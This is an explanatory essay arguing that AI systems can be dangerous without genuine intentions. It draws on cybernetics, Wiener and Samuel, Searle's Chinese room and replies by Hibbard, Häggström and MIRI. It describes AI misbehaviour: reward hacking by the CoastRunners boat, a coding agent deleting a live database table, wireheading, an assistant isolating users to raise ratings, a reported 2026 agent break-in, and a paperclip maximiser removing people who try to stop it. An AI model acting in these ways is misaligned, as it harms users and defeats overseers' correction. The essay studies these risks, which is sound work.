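# Dismissing AI risk because machines lack genuine intentions

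## The argument and the words it depends on

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a capable system could pursue a goal in a way that hurts people, and continue when they try to stop it. A common reply is that machines can't do this, because pursuing a goal takes a mind, which they lack. The computer scientist Walid Saba makes this argument about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he writes that these "statistical predictors don't have beliefs, desires and intentions", and so lack the mental states that are "a prerequisite to deciding on being harmful".

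Plenty of people hold this view without having read Saba, and his post surrounds it with other claims. On its own it has three steps:

1. AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions.
2. Only something that has beliefs, desires and intentions can pursue a goal.
3. So AI systems cannot pursue goals to people's harm.

The conclusion follows if "pursue a goal" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Step 1 raises old and hard questions about what a mind is, which can easily take up the whole discussion. Step 2 looks like common sense, and some people who worry about AI have helped make it look that way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems would tend to seek power, defines artificial agents "very roughly" as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.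 A reader who is sure that machines have no beliefs can conclude from this definition that the paper does not apply to machines.

### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a state of mind in which an agent is settled on doing something and plans around it. Somebody who intends to catch the 6.40 train sets an alarm, packs the night before and turns down an invitation to breakfast. A desire need not lead to such planning, and the same person may also want to sleep in without arranging anything around it. The philosopher Michael Bratman put this role in planning at the centre of his theory of intention. Intention also matters for blame. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm a sleepwalker causes by accident, even though the victim may be just as badly hurt.

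Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which is different from having an intention. A person lying in bed with no plans can still believe that it is raining, and that belief has intentionality because it is about the rain.

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and they distinguish derived from original intentionality. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use those letters that way, so its intentionality is derived from its users. The shopper's own thought that the milk has run out seems to be about milk without depending on users or makers in this way, and philosophers call its intentionality original. A critic of AI may well hold that everything a language model writes has only derived intentionality, as the shopping list does.

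Even if the critic is right that a machine's words mean nothing by themselves, it would take a further argument to show that the machine cannot aim at anything. This gap is easy to miss because "intentionality" and "intention" look alike, and even specialists confuse them. In *Agency as Internal Control*, a chapter on what makes an organism an agent, Babcock and McShea (2024) write that "goal directedness requires no intentionality", but the surrounding passage is about intentions and desires. Their point is that sunlight can guide a beetle without our having to suppose that the sunlight wants something.

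### Two ways of predicting a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the design stance predicts a thing's behaviour from what it was built to do. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, repeats Dennett's classic example of an alarm clock in a motel room. The traveller sets it and wakes up on time without knowing, or needing to know, how the clock keeps time.

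To take the intentional stance is to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If a woman sees a black sky, believes rain is coming and wants to stay dry, we can predict that she will take an umbrella. Dennett allowed the same treatment for a thermostat: we can say that it closes the switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees and wants it at 65. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different cues. No single chemical explanation covers all the animal's movements, so saying that it wants food captures something a chemical explanation would leave out. Saying that the thermostat wants something adds little, because one short mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

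People can take the intentional stance toward a thing without committing themselves to the view that it has a mind. Dennett went further and defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance. List expects many people to find this definition too dependent on the observer, and he amends it. Their disagreement bears on step 1. If Dennett is right, a machine has beliefs and desires, in the sense he thinks worth having, when people can predict its conduct well and in great detail by asking what it believes and wants. His critics think it takes more than that. Assessing the danger doesn't require settling this disagreement, because step 2 has problems either way.

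### Behaviour with a goal

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards one outcome from many starting points and corrects for disturbance, whatever goes on inside. Its two outward marks are persistence and plasticity, which Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate with a student on her way to a lecture. She shows persistence by returning to her path after a disturbance, as when she stops to say hello to a friend and then carries on towards the hall. She shows plasticity by reaching the hall by different routes, whether she sets out from her dormitory or from the dining hall.

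A bacterium swimming towards sugar in a dish shows the same two marks. It gets back on course each time small currents push it off, and it does this whether it starts at the edge of the dish or near the middle.

Lee and McShea proposed ways to measure persistence and plasticity, the two marks of goal-directedness. For persistence, they measure how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. For plasticity, they start it at increasing distances from the goal and compare the length of its path with a straight line. They applied both measures to bacteria climbing a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and they conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. The goal need not be a place; a thermostat, for example, steers a house towards a set temperature.

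A standard objection to defining goals by behaviour is that the definition includes too much. A ball rolling around in a bowl always comes back to the bottom, but few people would say that the ball has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball by requiring an internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another and correct the deviation. Babcock and McShea count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, but add that the rock controls no part of itself, whereas a bacterium controls the flagellum that propels it. Matthew Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that it is hard to give any definition of this kind that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial.

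This dispute matters much less for refuting step 2 than it would for giving a complete definition, because it is about borderline cases. A refutation needs only one clear case, such as a machine that satisfies Nagel's stricter requirement and that nobody credits with a mind.

### Two readings of "pursue a goal"

Biologists have long faced the ambiguity in step 2. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes a common distinction between teleology, actually having a goal, and teleonomy, acting as if one had a goal. When biologists write that bacteria "seek" nutrients, they usually mean that the bacteria act as if they had a goal.

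People who argue about whether AI has goals do not always say what they mean by "goal". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. In a Delphi study, anonymous participants give ratings, read one another's reasons and then rate again. One of the risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. One participant objected that AI has no goals of its own and attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another thought this objection took "agency" in far too human a sense, and recounted a story from social media about a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code by itself. The agent had deleted a table from a live database. In this expert's view, it was working through a subtask on its own checklist, in service of something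 its user did want, and that counted as pursuing a goal, however the goal had come about. The story is only an anecdote, but it shows how these two participants could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it was pursuing its own goals.

On the mental reading, to pursue a goal is to want something, form an intention to get it and act on that intention. Step 2 is then true by definition, but the conclusion is only that AI systems cannot pursue goals in the sense that involves a mind. The argument leaves open whether an AI system could mindlessly but reliably steer towards an outcome that kills people. Similarly, a sleepwalker cannot, by definition, commit a premeditated murder, but one who drives can still endanger the people they live with.

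On the behavioural reading, pursuing a goal means showing goal-directed behaviour. The conclusion would then be useful, because it would also rule out mindless steering. But step 2 becomes the factual claim that everything that steers persistently and plastically towards an outcome has beliefs, desires and intentions. One counterexample would refute that claim, and the bacterium in its dish looks like one.

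A defender might reply that the bacterium does have beliefs and desires of a very minimal kind, but the same standard would then have to apply in step 1. A standard low enough to include bacteria and thermostats will also include many AI systems, so step 1 fails. If the standard is raised until it excludes every AI system, it also excludes the bacterium, which still swims towards the sugar, so step 2 fails. The argument needs a standard that everything that steers can meet except the machines, and Saba doesn't offer one.

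### What would count as a counterexample

When applied to danger, the argument depends on a premise narrower than step 2, which its defenders rarely write down: when harm comes from the pursuit of a goal, a mind must intend it. A harmless bacterium can't refute this premise because it does no harm. A case refutes the premise if it meets three conditions.

- Nothing in the system intends harm.
- The system's behaviour shows persistence and plasticity.
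- The harm results from that steering, and not from accident.

The intentions of makers and users do not count under the first condition, because step 1 is only the claim that the machine has no mind. The condition also allows systems that contain minds, as long as none of those minds intends the harm. Harm from such a system would refute the hidden premise, and with it Saba's idea that harm has to begin with "deciding on being harmful", but it would not refute step 2. Only harm from a system with no mind in it at all would do that. In both kinds of case, the system's goal can be perfectly innocent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe through the subgoals an agent adopts to reach it.

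The third condition excludes cases like a rock falling off a cliff and killing a hiker. If the hiker had been standing two metres to the left, the rock would have missed, and nothing would have redirected it towards the hiker. The test is whether the harm still happens when the starting point changes or something is put in the way.

A goal-directed system can also do harm by accident. If a thermostat short-circuits and burns the house down, its steering had nothing to do with the fire. But if its sensor hangs in a cold draught, the thermostat may keep the boiler running while a frail man upstairs overheats. When he opens the windows to cool down, the draught gets worse and the boiler stays on. Here the harm comes from the steering, and the man's attempt to escape it makes it worse. This is a small counterexample, but it meets all three conditions.

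### Two other arguments, and some unlikely allies

The argument from missing intentions is different from the argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous, though the two are easy to confuse. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of reasons people give for not worrying, collects many claims that AI is too weak, such as that superintelligent machines are hundreds of years off or that current systems have only a "brittle mastery" of their problems. New systems can prove such claims wrong, but Step 1 is supposed to hold however capable the machines become. The survey also includes a claim that combines the two arguments, that intentionally malevolent AI is far off, which is partly about minds and partly about timing. Saba combines them too when he adds that language models cannot tell whether a step in a plan has succeeded, which is a claim about ability and needs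 its own evidence.

The other neighbouring view is that the danger lies in what people do with AI. One of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed wrote that the problem was people using AI in the wrong ways and relying on it too much, not AI being "bad". Saeri and colleagues have one category for harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon and another for capabilities that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, though they acknowledge that the two overlap in practice. Saba sets misuse aside at the start, along with hurricanes and earthquakes, and he is right to, because someone could accept all three steps of the argument and still worry about what people will do with the machines.

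People who doubt that machines have minds do not reliably dismiss the risk from them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that catastrophic risk requires no consciousness, hostility or explicit intention to harm, since a badly specified objective or unsafe incentives in an institution can produce dangerous behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise says that an AI that surpasses humans would not need hostile intentions to be dangerous, but calls it uncertain whether its goals would conflict with human ones. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable system must seek power, and that each stage between a first failure and a catastrophe needs its own argument. Refuting step 2 therefore removes a reason for ruling out the danger but does not show that the danger is large.

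Like Saba, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) firmly denies that there is anybody behind the text. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, he calls language models "text extrusion machines" and thinks that readers invent a mind behind the words. Yet he writes that a machine whose text opens applications or executes code has produced action in the world, "whether it has intent or not". He objects to talk of machine intentions because it shifts accountability from the company to the product. He grants that designers do not control every output, but says they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the machine can act. He wants policymakers to keep asking about those decisions.

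## Wiener and Samuel on self-guided and learning machines, 1943 to 1960

During the Second World War, engineers were working on machines that steered themselves at ships. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, used such a machine to argue that some machines have purposes. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. A shell takes time to reach the aircraft's height, so the predictor had to work out from tracking data where the aircraft would be by then. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

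### How a torpedo follows a ship

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as an example of a purposeful machine. Suppose the torpedo follows the sound of a ship's propellers, and the ship is 20 degrees to the right of the torpedo's course.

1. Two microphones pick up the noise, and the one on the right picks up more of it. The difference is a measure of the error, the gap between where the torpedo is heading and where the ship is.
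2. That difference turns the rudder to the right.
3. As the torpedo comes round, the error shrinks to 10 degrees and then to 2, and the rudder straightens.
4. If the ship swerves, the error grows again and the rudder turns again.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal from the target works against the error. In positive feedback, which some amplifiers use, the returning signal adds to the input and does not correct errors. Negative feedback can fail. If each correction overshoots, the next one is larger, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients' hands swing further and further as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

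They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admitted that this was vague and clarified it with contrasting cases. People make clocks for a purpose, and a clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun's owner may use it for a purpose but can also fire it at random, because hitting something isn't part of how a gun works. The torpedo is different because its steering depends on where the ship is.

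Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They added that such behaviour does not require a cause that comes after its effect. A sound-guided torpedo's rudder responds to the noise reaching its microphones at that moment, not to the future collision.

The torpedo shows persistence and plasticity, and it has the kind of internal correcting mechanism that Nagel required. Hardly anyone would say it has beliefs or desires. It is therefore a counterexample to step 2 of the argument from missing intentions, if "pursue a goal" is read behaviourally.

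A defender could answer that the intention to harm came from the crew who fired the torpedo. That is true of most torpedoes that sink ships. But if the loudest propellers within range belong to the ship that fired it, the torpedo turns around and follows that ship through every turn it makes to escape, although nobody intended to sink it.

### Taylor's objection

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought this definition counted too many things as purposeful. The 1943 paper defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor pointed out that an object standing still would then "behave" whenever other things moved around it. He also noticed that the paper never defined "correlation", and he took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand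 in some mutual relation. In that sense, even the ball in the bowl would have a goal, since it ends in a definite spatial relation to the bowl.

Taylor's deeper worry was how anyone could pick out the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. The torpedo reaches the ship, but it also explodes, and its fragments end up on the seabed. We call the ship its goal, rather than the seabed, perhaps only because we know what people use torpedoes for.

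The tests of persistence and plasticity give a partial answer. The torpedo's path bends to the left if the ship moves to the left, but it would stay the same if the seabed were a mile deeper. Someone who had never heard of naval warfare could discover this by experiment. The 1943 definition is too broad, but the torpedo's target does not depend on anyone's opinion of what torpedoes are for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their earlier paper. Their best-known example is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback,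 uses the example as an epigraph.

Taylor answered that purpose involves belief and desire, though he used both words broadly. He thought that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. On this account, which the previous section called the mental reading, the human driver has a purpose and the mechanical controls presumably have none. Taylor may have been right about what the word "purpose" means. But someone who accepts his account can still expect both cars to follow the man when he crosses the road, so it gives the man no reason to feel safer in front of the driverless car.

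Wimsatt observes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor and other critics were mainly objecting to "black box" assumptions, under which a thing is judged by its inputs and outputs without regard to how it works. This is a fair criticism of the 1943 paper, which deliberately left internal structure out of its method. It has less force against the torpedo, because an engineer can open one and trace the path from microphone to rudder.

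### Wiener's warning about machines that learn

The torpedo's makers knew how it would respond to a noise on the right, because they had built the response. By the end of the 1950s, some machines could alter their own responses, and Wiener thought the public had not understood the difference. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's maker would always control it and could intervene or change its policy at any time. He thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous.

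Wiener's main example was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, then picks the move with the best total. Its play looks rigid, and a trick that beats it once will probably beat it again. A learning machine also searches the record of past games for the weighting that best separates wins from losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, such machines could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, with tactics that might be quite unforeseen. He also noted that they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used the same strategy at every stage and it worked badly on an almost empty board.

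Wiener concluded that these machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. A game of checkers is weak evidence for that, since a programmer who loses every game can still switch off the computer. But Wiener also argued that people may learn too late that they ought to switch a machine off. He thought people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make eventually, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. Until then, a working off-switch is of little use to an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work perfectly well but who can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body.

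Wiener often attributed this danger to speed, but one of his own examples shows that speed isn't essential. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is enough time to check the stock, but the program maximizes output rather than profit, and the factory has no system to alert the owner when making more bottles stops being profitable.

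Wiener thought the same thing could happen with a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. This could happen without the machine wanting a war. Wiener wrote that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...".

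### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's seeming "intentions" are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer has also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

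This is a better argument than simply saying that machines have no intentions, because it explains why they seem to have them. It was also close to common opinion at the time. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions followed logically from the data and program that people fed into it.

Wiener had partly invited Samuel's reply. His article compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a duller Roman master, and mentioned the machine's "real tactical intentions". But he had not always thought that the danger lay in a rebellious will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a 1952 paper of Wiener's, quotes him as saying that machines threaten humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory and the war game fit that description,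 because in both, people give the machine a bad objective and it carries it out. Neither example requires the machine to have a will, so Samuel's denial that machines have one doesn't refute them.

### What Samuel put into his checkers program

How much of the program's play did Samuel put in? The answer depends on how it chose its moves and how it changed.

The program first searched a few moves ahead from the position on the board, listing its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It could not follow every line to the end of the game because there are too many. Instead, it scored the positions where it stopped and worked backwards, assuming that it would choose moves leading to high scores and its opponent would choose moves leading to low ones.

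The scores came from what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, which is a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = (w₁ × feature₁) + (w₂ × feature₂) + (w₃ × feature₃) + …

The features measured such things as mobility or control of the centre, and each weight, w, set how much its feature counted. Suppose position A rates 4 for mobility and 1 for control of the centre, while position B rates 1 and 3. With weights of 2 for mobility and 1 for the centre, A scores 9 and B scores 5, so the program moves towards A. With weights of 1 and 3 instead, A scores 7 and B scores 10, so the program moves towards B, even though the features and rules are the same.

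To learn, the program adjusted these weights. It compared its direct score for the current position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. Looking ahead is usually more reliable, so a gap between the two suggested that the direct score was wrong. If the direct score was too low, the program tended to raise the weights of the features that had favored the position, and if it was too high, to lower them. Over many games it tracked which features went with which errors. It also replaced features that seemed to contribute little with others from a reserve list. Samuel did not let the program change the value of being ahead in pieces, which gave the learning a fixed direction.

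In *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener described the program as one that "learns, or at least appears to learn". He defined learning without mentioning a mind, saying that a system learns if it adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs so that its performance tends to improve by some criterion of merit.

Samuel gave the program the rules of checkers, a method of search, a list of features and a procedure for changing their weights, but not the weights it ended up with. In his 1959 paper on the program, he stressed that it could learn to play better than its programmer even though nobody had specified the proper weight of each feature, or even whether the feature was good or bad.

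So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that the final weights and the moves followed from the program, the games it played and the workings of the computer. It is false if it means that Samuel chose those moves or could have predicted them. If he could have worked them out in advance, he could have played as well as the program did. Burck's phrase about logical consequences is ambiguous in the same way, since a person can write down axioms without knowing most of the theorems that follow from them.

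Samuel knew that his program surprised people, and his reply does not depend on denying it. He claimed that the program's apparent intentions came from its programmer. Its sub-goals, such as controlling the centre, all served the goal he had given it, winning at checkers. Samuel also wanted the program to win, so the aim it got from him was one he held himself. This makes it easy to assume that any aim a program gets from its programmer is one the programmer holds.

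### The boat that did not finish the race

In a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, a program could score highly without doing what the researchers wanted. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the experiment that December in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The researchers were training the program to play *CoastRunners*, a video game about a motorboat race. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring a higher score. They wanted it to race well, and most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But *CoastRunners* awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race.

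The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to arrive just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race. On average, the program scored about 20 per cent higher than human players.

Samuel's account of machine intentions fits this boat well. The researchers specified the end in advance, which was to score points. Circling in the lagoon was subsidiary to that end, and the program arrived at it through a learning procedure that people had written. The program did not malfunction, and its behavior can be explained without giving it a will of its own. But nobody at OpenAI wanted the boat to circle. An aim can derive entirely from what programmers specify and still be one they would reject as soon as they saw it.

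People now call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that whoever set the score did not want. It comes up again with the far more capable agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The researchers made the mistake by choosing the wrong score, and that matters for deciding who should fix it and who is to blame. But the worry about dangerous machines remains, because people will go on making such mistakes. Wiener's war game contains the same one. The boat example shows only that behavior derived from the programmer may not be what the programmer wanted. It does not show that criticism comes too late, because the boat hurt nobody and the researchers could watch it circling and change the score.

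Samuel never withdrew his objection. In his comments of 1981 he called Wiener's later concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession", and said the fears had proved largely unjustified, since computers had made a very large positive contribution to human progress. This is a reasonable judgement of the two decades after 1960, but it is evidence about the machines of that period, few of which learned anything or acted without a person nearby.

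### Whose goals they are

Some philosophers still hold a version of Samuel's view, and give it a firmer basis than he did. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) treats the 1943 paper as a leading example of a mistake about purpose. He builds on an old distinction that he traces through Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it, while an organism has an intrinsic purpose because it grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity. In Nahas's view, a goal must originate in an agent that can be said to have it, so a machine's purposes make sense only in relation to some living thing's aims. If he is right, the torpedo has a goal only because people give it one, just as they give the word "milk" on a shopping list its meaning.

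The question remains open. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hans Jonas also held that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose, and he looked for its reality in lived experience rather than in scientific explanation. Falk, however, defends negative feedback as an account of what purposiveness is and argues against Taylor in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*.

If Nahas is right, machines would have no ends of their own in his sense, however cleverly they worked out the means. Their goals could always be traced to the people who wrote their objectives, trained them or gave them tasks. There would be no reason to expect a machine to acquire ends with no human source, and good reason to ask its makers to answer for the ends it has. This would support Salvaggio's complaint that talk of machine intentions lets companies avoid responsibility.

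This conclusion concerns where goals come from, but a safety engineer also needs to know what the machine will do. The boat is a problem for the view that a machine's sub-goals mean nothing apart from human aims. The researchers wanted a good race, and circling in the lagoon did nothing for it. If the circling had a purpose because it served the score they had set, then a machine can have a derived purpose that runs against its makers' wishes. If it had no purpose, then purposeless behaviour can be just as regular and just as hard to put up with. Either way, the boat keeps circling until somebody notices and changes the score.

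## Searle in 2014 and Saba on language models

Samuel denied that machines have a will because he thought people had put in everything that came out of them. The American philosopher John Searle reached a similar view through an argument about what computers can understand. In October 2014 he used that argument in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review in The New York Review of Books of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book warning that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Saba, writing later about language models, also denies that machines have minds, but adds a testable claim about what the machines can do.

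### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. If told that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, it could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger. Some people concluded that the program understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied by imagining himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for which shapes to hand back in response to others. The people outside regard the papers they send in as questions and the ones he returns as answers, and the rules are so good that the answers could have come from a native speaker. Yet Searle doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program also just matches shapes by rule, so he concluded that it understands nothing either.

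Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, with its rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this ever since. Functionalists, who define a belief or a desire by its role in a system, reject his conclusion.

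Searle thought that some machines can think, because brains are machines, and that people might one day build a thinking machine out of other materials. He denied only that running a program is ever enough by itself to produce thought. He also held that a system can "have human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and gave his desk adding machine as an example. The Chinese room thought experiment depends on this, because it works only if answers given without understanding can be just as good as answers given with it.

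Searle also imagined a man doing the same work inside a robot. Symbols reach him from the robot's sensors, and the symbols he sends out drive its motors. The man knows none of this, so, as Searle says, "he doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". But the arm still moves, and if it is swinging a hammer, it could injure anyone within reach, even if Searle is right about everything that goes on inside the robot.

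### From no consciousness to no danger

By 2014 Searle was putting his point in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the original argument does not directly support this change, since someone might hold that a program could understand without being conscious. In the review, his reasoning about danger runs as follows:

1. Computers are not conscious.
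2. Without consciousness, a machine cannot have a real motive.
3. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up by themselves and killing us.

Searle compared himself with his pocket calculator to show how little goes on in a computer. When he adds 2 and 2, the computation is real whatever anyone else thinks. The calculator only goes through a series of electrical states, which become a sum when a conscious person interprets them as one. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post that quotes this passage, calls the distinction something like a semantic quibble. It may be more than that as a claim about computation, but it doesn't help us judge whether a machine is dangerous. Searle says that the electrical states exist whether or not anyone interprets them. If an engineer wired the calculator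 to a valve, those states would open the valve even if nobody interpreted them as arithmetic.

Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In the same review, though, he found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. Such robots would have to find people and chase them when they ran, so Searle accepted that a machine with no mind could hunt people down if somebody wanted it to. He thought it unrealistic that machines would set out to do this from their own beliefs and desires. But a machine can also steadily pursue something that neither it nor its makers wanted, as the *CoastRunners* boat did on a small scale.

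Searle anticipated the objection that behaviour is all that matters. He agreed that it is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly a plane or drive a car, nobody need care whether it is conscious. But "if we are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence destroying us", he wrote, it matters whether the malice is real, and he held that malice cannot be real without consciousness.

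This is a good answer to somebody who fears that a machine will come to hate them, but it is less useful to an airline passenger. Suppose an autopilot is set to hold an altitude of 2,000 metres on a route where the ground rises to 2,500. It corrects for every gust and flies the plane into the mountain. The autopilot has no malice, and on Searle's view it has no motives at all. But he has already granted that behaviour is enough for flying a plane, so it is also enough for flying one into a mountain.

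In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine defends Searle by arguing that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs, because they don't want anything. The comparison overlooks that an autopilot brings a plane back to its course, whereas a table pushed aside stays where it is. Levine adds that a mouse can feel fear and desire while his laptop, for all its processing, cannot. He takes this as evidence that consciousness doesn't simply arise from processing information. If he is right, computers could become far more capable without becoming any more conscious, and their lack of consciousness would be no reason to expect them to be safe.

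### Three replies to Searle

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) rejects the inference from "no real motivation" to "not a real danger". Searle had written that unless the builders of an artificial brain get its inner processes right, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard thinks this is backwards because the danger of AI lies in what it does. Searle's remark is reasonable as a point about how to build a brain, but to dismiss the danger he also needs something like the claim that behavior is irrelevant to danger, and that claim fails. Hibbard points out that Google went to great lengths to design safety into its self-driving cars, which could hurt people without being malicious.

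Hibbard also lists dangers that involve no malice. One is what researchers call wireheading, in which a computer deludes itself about what it observes or changes the source of approval for its actions, for example by changing people. Suppose a company trains an assistant to get high ratings from its users. If lonely users give higher ratings, the training could favour an assistant that gradually talks users out of seeing their friends. This could happen even if the assistant wished them no harm and nobody at the company had thought of it.

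In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post on the Oxford University Press blog, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he doesn't find the Chinese room convincing, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks what follows if a computer has no real desires. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would need internal states that play the role of desires, which Häggström calls "z-desires", short for zombie desires. If a person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, the duplicate can come to z-want it, and will cheer at the same goals. It can also come to z-want humanity dead, if a person can come to want that. Häggström is disputing the assumption that a machine without real motives can't have anything that plays the same role.

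Häggström recognises that a computer copy of a whole human brain is a speculative example, and he adds a more ordinary one. A chess program that tunes itself by playing many games may develop a tendency to line up its rooks on a particular file, even though no programmer asked for it. His argument shows that Searle's premises do not rule out a machine that works towards killing people, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine will do so.

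The third reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* argues mainly that Searle misread the Bostrom book he was reviewing. MIRI denies that Bostrom's argument is about malicious machines, and therefore rejects Searle's assumption that a superintelligence would have to be "maliciously motivated" to destroy us.

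### Whether Bostrom's case needs malice

MIRI's best evidence is Bostrom's own text, where he defines superintelligence without taking a position on whether the machine is conscious. In a footnote he adds that he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, and says he disagrees with Searle, but calls the question irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI remarks that Searle never mentions these passages.

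Bostrom's favourite example is a machine programmed to make as many paperclips as it can. If it becomes superintelligent, it predicts that people will try to stop it from turning everything into paperclips, and it removes them for that reason, without any anger. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom MIRI quotes, says the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He calls a decision high-quality if it serves the objective a human designer has specified, and the designer may have specified it badly.

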